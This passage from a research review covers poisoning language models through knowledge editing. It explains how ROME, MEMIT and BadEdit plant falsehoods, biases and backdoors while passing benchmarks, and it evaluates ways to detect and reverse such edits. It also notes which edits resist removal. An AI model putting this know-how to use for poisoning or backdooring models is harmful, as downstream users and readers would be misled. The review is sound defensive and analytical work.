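Chen and colleagues conclude that commonsense falsehoods are easier to plant than specialist ones. ROME's efficacy clearly fits this conclusion in Llama3-8B and the later Mistral, but in Alpaca and Vicuna the specialist falsehoods did slightly better. The difference is much more consistent in portability, their term for whether the edit still works when the question uses another name for the subject, such as "immunizations" for vaccines. With ROME, portability in Llama3-8B was 72% for commonsense falsehoods and 29% for specialist ones, and in the other four models it never exceeded 17% for specialist ones. This fits the way ROME works, since a different name produces a different key. Someone who uses a synonym for an obscure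 medical term may therefore not see a false claim planted about it.

In-context editing beat ROME in every case except commonsense falsehoods in Llama3-8B. It requires the falsehood to be in the prompt every time, so it is of little use to someone who publishes altered weights. Someone who runs a chatbot service and writes its prompts can use it, and has little reason to edit the weights.

Planted facts also carry poorly into reasoning. Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *EditRisk-Bench*, a benchmark from May 2026, tested questions whose answers depend on chaining several facts together. After ROME edits, Llama3-8B gave the planted fact 100% of the time when asked for it directly. It gave the final answer that follows from the planted facts only 21.0% of the time, up from 15.6% before editing. With MEMIT, the second figure barely moved, from 15.0% to 16.1%. Mao and colleagues conclude that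 malicious editing reliably corrupts reasoning, but for these two methods their own results suggest that the falsehood mostly stays where the attacker put it. (The score doesn't show how many of the remaining answers were true, so the edits may have done harm of some other kind.)

ROME did better with edits that reflect real changes in the world, reaching 45.6% on multi-step questions about them in Llama3-8B. Mao and colleagues take this to mean that models absorb plausible claims more readily, which would help attackers if it also held for plausible lies. But they give no score for the unedited model on these questions, so it is hard to say how much of the 45.6% is due to the edits.

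### How much else changes

An attacker would like the planted falsehood to be the only difference between the edited model and the original. Chen and colleagues tested this by running Llama3-8B through four general benchmarks after single ROME edits that planted misinformation. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, went from 62.4% to 61.1%, and on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, from 35.8% to 35.2%. Scores for mathematics and for textual inference moved by 0.04 points. They call the attack highly stealthy on this basis. (The mathematics score was 99.6% before and after, surprisingly high for a model of this size, so that row may not be worth much.)

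Mao and colleagues measured locality directly, and it was poor:

| Model | ROME, edit success | ROME, locality | MEMIT, edit success | MEMIT, locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 99.1% | 41.7% | 72.1% | 36.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.2% | 50.3% | 89.6% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.4% | 41.5% | 99.3% | 42.3% |

These results are compatible with Chen and colleagues' because the two measure different things. A benchmark score is the share of general questions that a model answers correctly, and nearly all of those questions are unrelated to the edited fact. Locality is how often the edited model repeats the original model's correct answers to prompts that the edit should not affect. (The printed formula instead selects prompts that the *edited* model answers correctly, presumably by mistake, since that would make every score 100%.) Many of the edits come from RippleEdits, a dataset for studying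 how an edit affects related facts, so the locality prompts are probably much more closely related to the edited fact than benchmark questions are. Locality is also a harder test to pass than CounterFact's specificity score, which compares only two answers.

Mao and colleagues also ran the four general benchmarks on Llama3-8B, and no score fell by more than 1.3 points after they used ROME to plant misinformation. The benchmark scores stayed nearly intact even though the same study found a locality of about 42%. The study adds less support for the benchmark result than it seems to, because its figures for models edited with biased statements are identical to Chen and colleagues' and can't count as a second measurement.

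An attacker's edited model can easily pass a general benchmark. A user who asks several questions related to the planted falsehood has a fair chance of getting strange answers, but needs a reason to ask about that subject. Small unedited models also give strange answers, so such answers alone don't show that a model has been edited.

Chen and colleagues' experiments with bias are also evidence against locality. They used ROME to plant single stereotyped sentences, such as one linking poor performance in mathematics to women. In Llama3-8B, the share of answers that matched the planted stereotype rose from 44% to 92% for gender and from 15% to 100% for race. They then tested the edited models on questions from the BBQ benchmark to see whether the models would name a person or group when the right response was that there wasn't enough information. Planting one sentence about gender raised the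 bias scores for race, religion and sexual orientation as well as gender.

They describe this as a catastrophic effect on fairness. Some of the effect may come from the model becoming readier to give definite answers, since the edit replaces "unknown" with one. Such a model would score as more biased in every category even if the stereotype had not spread. Either way, unrelated answers changed. That helps an attacker who wants a generally prejudiced model but hurts one who wants to stay hidden, because a user could see the difference by running a fairness benchmark, though perhaps not by running a different one.

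### Backdoors

A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains the attacker's chosen trigger, and then gives the output the attacker wants. Inserting a backdoor differs from inserting a false fact because the trigger must work in any sentence, and its key varies with the surrounding words. Li and colleagues therefore adapted MEMIT's approach to fit several examples containing the trigger at once, along with ordinary examples that protect normal behaviour.

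Li and colleagues' attack needed 15 samples and took 120 seconds on GPT-2 XL and 380 seconds on GPT-J. It succeeded more than 96% of the time on each of the four tasks they tested, before any further training. Accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by less than one point. The fine-tuning attacks they compared it with used 67,349 samples and took between 1.3 and 4.8 hours.

The gap in data is smaller than those numbers suggest, because the fine-tuning attacks didn't need the whole dataset. With 1,500 samples, a fine-tuned backdoor in GPT-2 XL worked 97% of the time, and with 15 it worked 74%. Fine-tuning's clearer disadvantage was its side effects. At every sample size, it lowered the model's score on an unrelated question-answering test by about a quarter or more, while editing hardly changed the score.

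BadEdit is probably the best evidence that editing gives an attacker something that ordinary training doesn't, but it used old models, and some of its tests for side effects are weak. Without examples in the prompt, the unedited GPT-2 XL correctly classified film reviews as positive or negative 57.8% of the time, not much better than guessing, so the attack had little accuracy to reduce. The test with examples in the prompt is more convincing, because the unedited model scored 86.1% and the backdoored model did equally well.

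Attackers may soon no longer need a purpose-built method. In November 2026, *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (Wang, Lu and Li, 2026) and *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reported that general-purpose language models could implant backdoors in other models by directly altering their weights.

### Is the risk serious?

Youssef and colleagues argue that editing methods are attractive to attackers, and only part of their case concerns how well the methods perform. Free toolkits let people with modest programming skills edit many different models, and researchers have already demonstrated several harmful uses. People can upload modified models to sites such as Hugging Face, where nobody verifies that the weights came from the training described on the page. Hardly anyone is looking for malicious edits, and a user who notices a false answer will most likely attribute it to the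 ordinary unreliability of language models.

They imagine an attacker who publishes a model that really is better at summarizing news but also contains a few planted political falsehoods. This is more worrying than PoisonGPT because it gives people a reason to choose the attacker's copy. They also cite an experiment by Ju and colleagues (2024) in which falsehoods planted with ROME spread from edited models to unedited ones as the models conversed. Ju and colleagues had first trained the edited models to be more persuasive, so the spread can't be attributed to editing alone.

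Youssef and colleagues rate the companies that build or adapt models as least vulnerable, followed by people who run open models themselves. The most vulnerable are those who only read what others produce with such models, such as the readers of a journalist who relied on an edited one. These ratings seem reasonable, but they are judgements and aren't based on a count of actual victims.

Youssef and colleagues discuss three objections. One is that editing ruins models. They reply that researchers keep repairing the methods and that other kinds of editor don't seem to have this problem. That is too optimistic for large-scale editing, since many of the repaired methods still break down after thousands of edits. But an attacker who wants to plant a single falsehood can ignore the objection, because one edit seldom does visible damage.

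Another objection is that most people use proprietary models, whose weights outsiders cannot edit. Youssef and colleagues answer that journalists and organizations with confidential data often prefer models they can run themselves, and that an employee with access could edit a proprietary model. This shows that some people are exposed, but none of the attack studies measured how many of them would download a stranger's altered copy.

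The last objection is that unedited models already produce falsehoods and biased text, so editing adds nothing new. Youssef and colleagues respond that an edit can target a particular subject and so may escape tests that look for systematic patterns. This is persuasive for a single false fact but less so for bias, where Chen and colleagues found the kind of broad shift that such tests look for. Careful fine-tuning can also plant a particular falsehood, though less reliably, so much of the danger comes from trusting altered weights of unknown origin and would exist without ROME and MEMIT.

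## Checking a model for edits and undoing them

Someone can largely determine whether a downloaded model was edited by comparing it with a clean copy from the original developer. Without a clean copy, they have to rely on tests that work only for some models and editing methods, and researchers have tried these tests almost entirely on edits they made themselves.

### With a trusted original

The quickest check is to compare hashes. A hash is a short string computed from the whole contents of a file, and changing even one weight changes it. If the hashes of the downloaded files match those of the developer's files, the weights are the developer's. Comparing hashes would have shown that the PoisonGPT upload differed from EleutherAI's own files. A mismatch doesn't prove that someone edited the model's facts, because converting a model to another file format or rounding its weights to save memory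 also changes the hash.

A user who finds a mismatch can subtract one set of weights from the other. After a single ROME edit, the difference is zero everywhere except in one matrix, where it has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of the same row. In GPT-2 XL that matrix has 10.24 million entries, but 8,000 numbers describe the whole change. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce this pattern. Full fine-tuning changes nearly every matrix in many directions. LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains small matrices added to the original weights, also makes low-rank changes, but usually of a rank above one and in many layers.

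MEMIT leaves a less striking difference. Its formula limits the rank of the change to each edited layer to the number of new facts. One fact gives a rank-one change in each of several neighbouring layers, and a thousand facts can give a change of rank 1,000.

Anyone who has the original model can undo an edit by discarding the edited copy. Undoing the edit is harder when the copy is worth keeping, for example because a stranger has also trained it to summarize news better. The difference between the two models' weights then includes the changes from that training, and a rank-one edit no longer stands out. None of the detection studies tested this case.

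### With only the suspect weights

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, looked for signs of editing that need no original for comparison. One is the similarity between a matrix's rows. ROME adds a multiple of one shared vector to every row, and if most of the multiples have the same sign, the rows all shift the same way. Take two perpendicular rows, (1,0) and (0,1), whose cosine similarity is 0. Adding (1,1) to both gives (2,1) and (1,2), with a similarity of 0.8. Adding it to one and subtracting it from the other gives −0.89 instead. The test averages this similarity over all pairs of the $n$ rows:

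$$\text{pcs}(W) = \frac{1}{n^2-n}\sum_{i \neq j} \cos(w_i, w_j)$$

The test worked on two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, where more than 80% of the rows shifted in the same direction. The average for GPT-2 XL's edited matrix rose from 0.00009 to between 0.006 and 0.018, depending on the type of fact, and the edited layer stood out clearly from all the others. The test failed on the newer Llama-3-8B because about half the rows shifted each way and the effects cancelled out.

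A second approach splits the edited matrix into rank-one pieces, sorted by size:

$$W' = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$$

ROME's change has to be strong enough to force a new answer, so it should show up among the largest pieces. In GPT-2 XL, the largest piece pointed in almost the same direction as the edit (a similarity of 0.98). In GPT-J the similarity was 0.77, and in Llama-3-8B the edit was spread over several pieces, none with a similarity above 0.37.

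Removing the largest pieces should therefore remove the edit. Youssef and colleagues tried this on single edits and counted how often the model's next token matched the original model's:

| Method and model | Pieces removed per matrix | Old output restored | Planted output remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| ROME, GPT-J | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| ROME, Llama-3-8B | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% |
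| ROME, Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 62.9% | 26.1% |
| MEMIT, Mistral-7B | 54 | 74.8% | 1.8% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B | 33 | 54.9% | 6.1% |

These results use the number of removed pieces that worked best for each model, which a user wouldn't know in advance. For ROME this hardly matters, since removing 15 would have worked nearly as well in all four models. Removing 15 pieces also left the edited Llama-3-8B's scores on six general tests about the same.

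Edits made with AlphaEdit, which writes facts into directions that the model hardly uses, are much harder to undo this way. The best result in Llama-3-8B was 64%, and it required removing 2,162 of the 4,096 pieces of each edited matrix. Youssef and colleagues ran the general tests only on models edited with ROME, so it isn't clear how well a model would still work after losing that many pieces.

The same operation can help detect an edit. The researchers removed between 0 and 15 pieces, had the model continue 100 Wikipedia passages each time, and counted how many different continuations each passage got. The average was 2.46 for edited GPT-J and 1.37 for unedited GPT-J. For Llama-3-8B, the averages were 1.84 and 1.36. The study gives no threshold or error rate, so it is hard to say how often the test would be right about a given model.

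Their other tool, EditScope, is meant to recover the planted answer from the weights. They put an edited matrix into the model, fed it five meaningless tokens, and trained one layer until the model output the planted answer. After training on 600 edits, EditScope recovered the planted answer for 96.5% of new ROME edits in Llama-3-8B and 91.2% in Qwen2.5-7B. For MEMIT edits, the rate was 91.2% in Qwen2.5-7B and 66.2% in Mistral-7B. For AlphaEdit edits, it was less than 3%.

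This is of limited use to someone who downloads a model. The training edits were all made to the clean model, and anyone who has that model can compare weights instead. Someone without it would have to make training edits to the suspect model, which nobody has tested. The user also has to know which matrix to examine, and the method recovers only an answer, such as "Paris", without the subject. A separate classifier used the weights to predict which of 30 relations an edit involved, but it was right 65% of the time in GPT-2 XL and 27% in Llama-3-8B.

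### With outputs and internal states

Mao and colleagues trained a small classifier on GPT-2 XL's outputs and internal states to tell edited facts from unedited ones. They report high accuracy for ROME and MEMIT, but the classifier did not work well on editing methods it hadn't been trained on. It also checks one fact at a time, so the user must already have a list of suspect facts.

The classifier probably works in part because models assign unnaturally high probabilities to edited facts. In an example from *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Wen and Zhang, 2025), GPT-2 XL originally named Microsoft as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 with a probability of 0.258. After a ROME edit, it named Apple with a probability of 0.992.

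General benchmarks miss a single edit because so few of their questions concern it. In a benchmark of 1,000 questions, one changed answer lowers the score by only 0.1 points. In Mao and colleagues' tests of Llama3-8B, the BoolQ score after ROME edits varied by about 0.9 points from run to run. The drop would be noticeable only if the edit made a few dozen answers wrong.

Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, detects edits a little better in some models. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, found that single ROME edits raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5 on average. But in Llama-3.2-3B it rose only from 9.46 to 9.59, a change nobody would notice without the original model's score for comparison.

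Mao and colleagues also conclude that weight edits are hard to undo without the original model. But their reversal experiment covered only edits made through the prompt, and the results from removing pieces of the matrix contradict their conclusion for ROME.

### Are the old facts still there?

In May 2026, Holmov and colleagues asked whether one correction could undo many different edits. They trained a mask, a grid of ones and zeros the size of the edited matrix, which keeps some weights and sets the rest to zero. They trained it to make the old answer more probable than the planted one, to remove few weights, and to keep the model's behaviour close to the original's. For ROME, they trained each mask on 3,000 single edits and tested it on 1,700 others. For MEMIT, they edited 1,000 facts together, trained the mask on one of the edited layers, and tested it on 1,000 different edits.

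| Method and model | Weights removed | Training edits reversed | New edits reversed | New edits: same top answer as original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 83% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, Llama-3.2-3B | 10.0% | 90% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3% | 87% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 82% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama-3.2-3B | 8.8% | 87% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9% | 88% | 70% | 60% |

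The paper reports that over 80% of training edits and over 70% of new ones were reversed, which slightly overstates the ROME result in Qwen. To count as reversed, an edit only needs the old answer to score higher than the planted one, so the last column better shows what a user would see.

They conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress old facts rather than erase them. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit made the edited layer's contribution to the answer 35 times as large as usual, and attention in later layers carried that signal forward. The MLP layers above the edit still behaved much as they had for the old fact. The mask removed the surge in attention. When the researchers kept the mask in place during new edits, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%, so a mask might also protect a model against later tampering, though far from completely.

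The mask is hard to use as a repair because training it requires the clean model, a large set of practice edits and the true answers. The test facts involved the same ten relations as the training facts, so the mask may partly have learned the usual answers for those relations. Masking can also make the model worse. With MEMIT in Llama-3.2-3B, perplexity rose from 9.46 originally to 10.78 after editing and 12.53 after masking. Holmov and colleagues did not test AlphaEdit.

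*Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) seems to support the idea that editing suppresses the old answer. It describes "superficial editing", in which an edited model passes the usual tests but returns to its old answer in certain contexts. For example, a model edited to name a new US president went back to Biden when the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" was placed before the prompt. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, placing a Wikipedia summary of the old answer before the prompt brought that answer back in 55% of cases for ROME, 53% for MEMIT and 73% for AlphaEdit.

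Xie and colleagues built the test set from cases where an edited model had already gone back to its old answer, so those percentages are not general failure rates. A more basic problem is that every passage they added contains the old answer, so the model could be copying it from the prompt rather than recalling it. They traced the effect to particular attention heads in later layers, and switching those off cut the old answer's probability after ROME edits from 57% to 36%. This doesn't rule out copying, because switching off heads that copy from the prompt would also lower that probability.

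Wen and Zhang found contrary evidence. They fine-tuned the model that ROME had edited to name Apple as the developer of Windows Mobile. Apple's probability fell from 0.992 to below 0.05 within about one pass through the data, but the model's answer changed to Intel, not back to Microsoft. This was the usual pattern across their 50 edited facts, and they take it to mean that ROME erases old knowledge well.

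ROME still seems to suppress the old fact in the edited matrix rather than erase it. It adds to the old weights instead of replacing them, and removing the largest pieces of that matrix often restores the old answer without any training on that answer. Fine-tuning probably weakens the edit without cleanly removing it, so the layer still produces something wrong for the subject. A user can then see the planted answer disappear and a different false one take its place.

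### Does fine-tuning remove edits?

Many people fine-tune a downloaded model for their own work, and it would be convenient if that also removed any edits. Wen and Zhang tested this with few edits, and Cheng, Youssef and colleagues tested it with many in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (2026; first version 2025).

| | Wen and Zhang | Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-2 XL, Llama3-8B | GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Llama2-7B, Llama3.1-8B |
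| Editing methods | ROME, MEMIT, MALMEN, fine-tuning | MEMIT, AlphaEdit, MEND |
| Edits in one model | 1, or 10 with MEMIT | 100 to 10,000 |
| Later training | Web text, simple facts, film reviews, instructions | Commonsense and multi-step questions |

Wen and Zhang's set-up is closer to an attack that plants one falsehood. They removed any text from the new training data that shared significant words with the edited prompts, but the edits still faded, and much more than facts the model had learned in its original training. ROME's edits lasted best when the new training used short factual statements like those used for editing, and worst when it used web text, film reviews or instructions. MEMIT's edits faded more than ROME's.

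Cheng and colleagues found that survival depends heavily on the model and the method. These are their success rates for Llama2 on zsRE, a question-answering dataset that requires the model to produce the new answer itself:

| Method and number of edits | Before | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, 100 | 86.0% | 76.3% | 22.7% |
| AlphaEdit, 100 | 93.3% | 58.0% | 21.8% |
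| MEMIT, 1,000 | 51.4% | 46.5% | 10.2% |
| AlphaEdit, 1,000 | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |
| MEMIT, 10,000 | 48.6% | 48.6% | 14.0% |
| AlphaEdit, 10,000 | 84.3% | 46.0% | 24.4% |

With 100 edits, LoRA training lowered MEMIT's score by 9.7 points and AlphaEdit's by 35.4. Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit suffers more because later training can overwrite its little-used directions without hurting performance on the new task. AlphaEdit also started with a higher score, so it had more room to drop. With 1,000 edits, it still scored slightly higher than MEMIT after LoRA training.

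Full fine-tuning removed most edits from Llama2 but almost none of MEMIT's edits from GPT-J, where the success rate for 100 edits fell only from 99.1% to 98.0%. Some edits began to work only after fine-tuning, perhaps because the training removed other edits that had been interfering with them. The edits that lasted tended to have common words as answers, such as "English" or "piano".

The paper's tables disagree about which Llama2 results belong to LoRA and which to DoRA, a close variant, so the 9.7-point drop may be DoRA's. Its advice on removing edits is less reliable. Cheng and colleagues report that training only the edited layers, or only the unedited layers, removes more edits than training the whole model. But the whole-model scores in that comparison match their GPT-2 XL results, not their Llama2 results. In the Llama2 figures given elsewhere in the paper, training the whole model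 with LoRA left 66% of 100 AlphaEdit edits working, the same as training only the edited layers.

Wen and Zhang agree that training the edited layer damages an edit most, and they found that leaving that layer alone protects the edit. When they trained only the layers above the 40th in GPT-2 XL, which has 48, edited facts survived just as well as ordinary ones did. A planted fact will therefore probably remain if a user fine-tunes only the top layers.

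The BadEdit paper, by contrast, claims that its backdoors survive later fine-tuning. This may be partly because ordinary training data seldom contains the trigger, so it rarely trains the model to respond to the trigger differently. That can't be the whole reason, since Wen and Zhang's edits faded without any related text in the training data. BadEdit also fits several examples of the trigger at once, which may make the link harder to remove than one built from a single statement. Neither fine-tuning study tested backdoors, so their results give no reason to think that fine-tuning a suspect model removes a backdoor.
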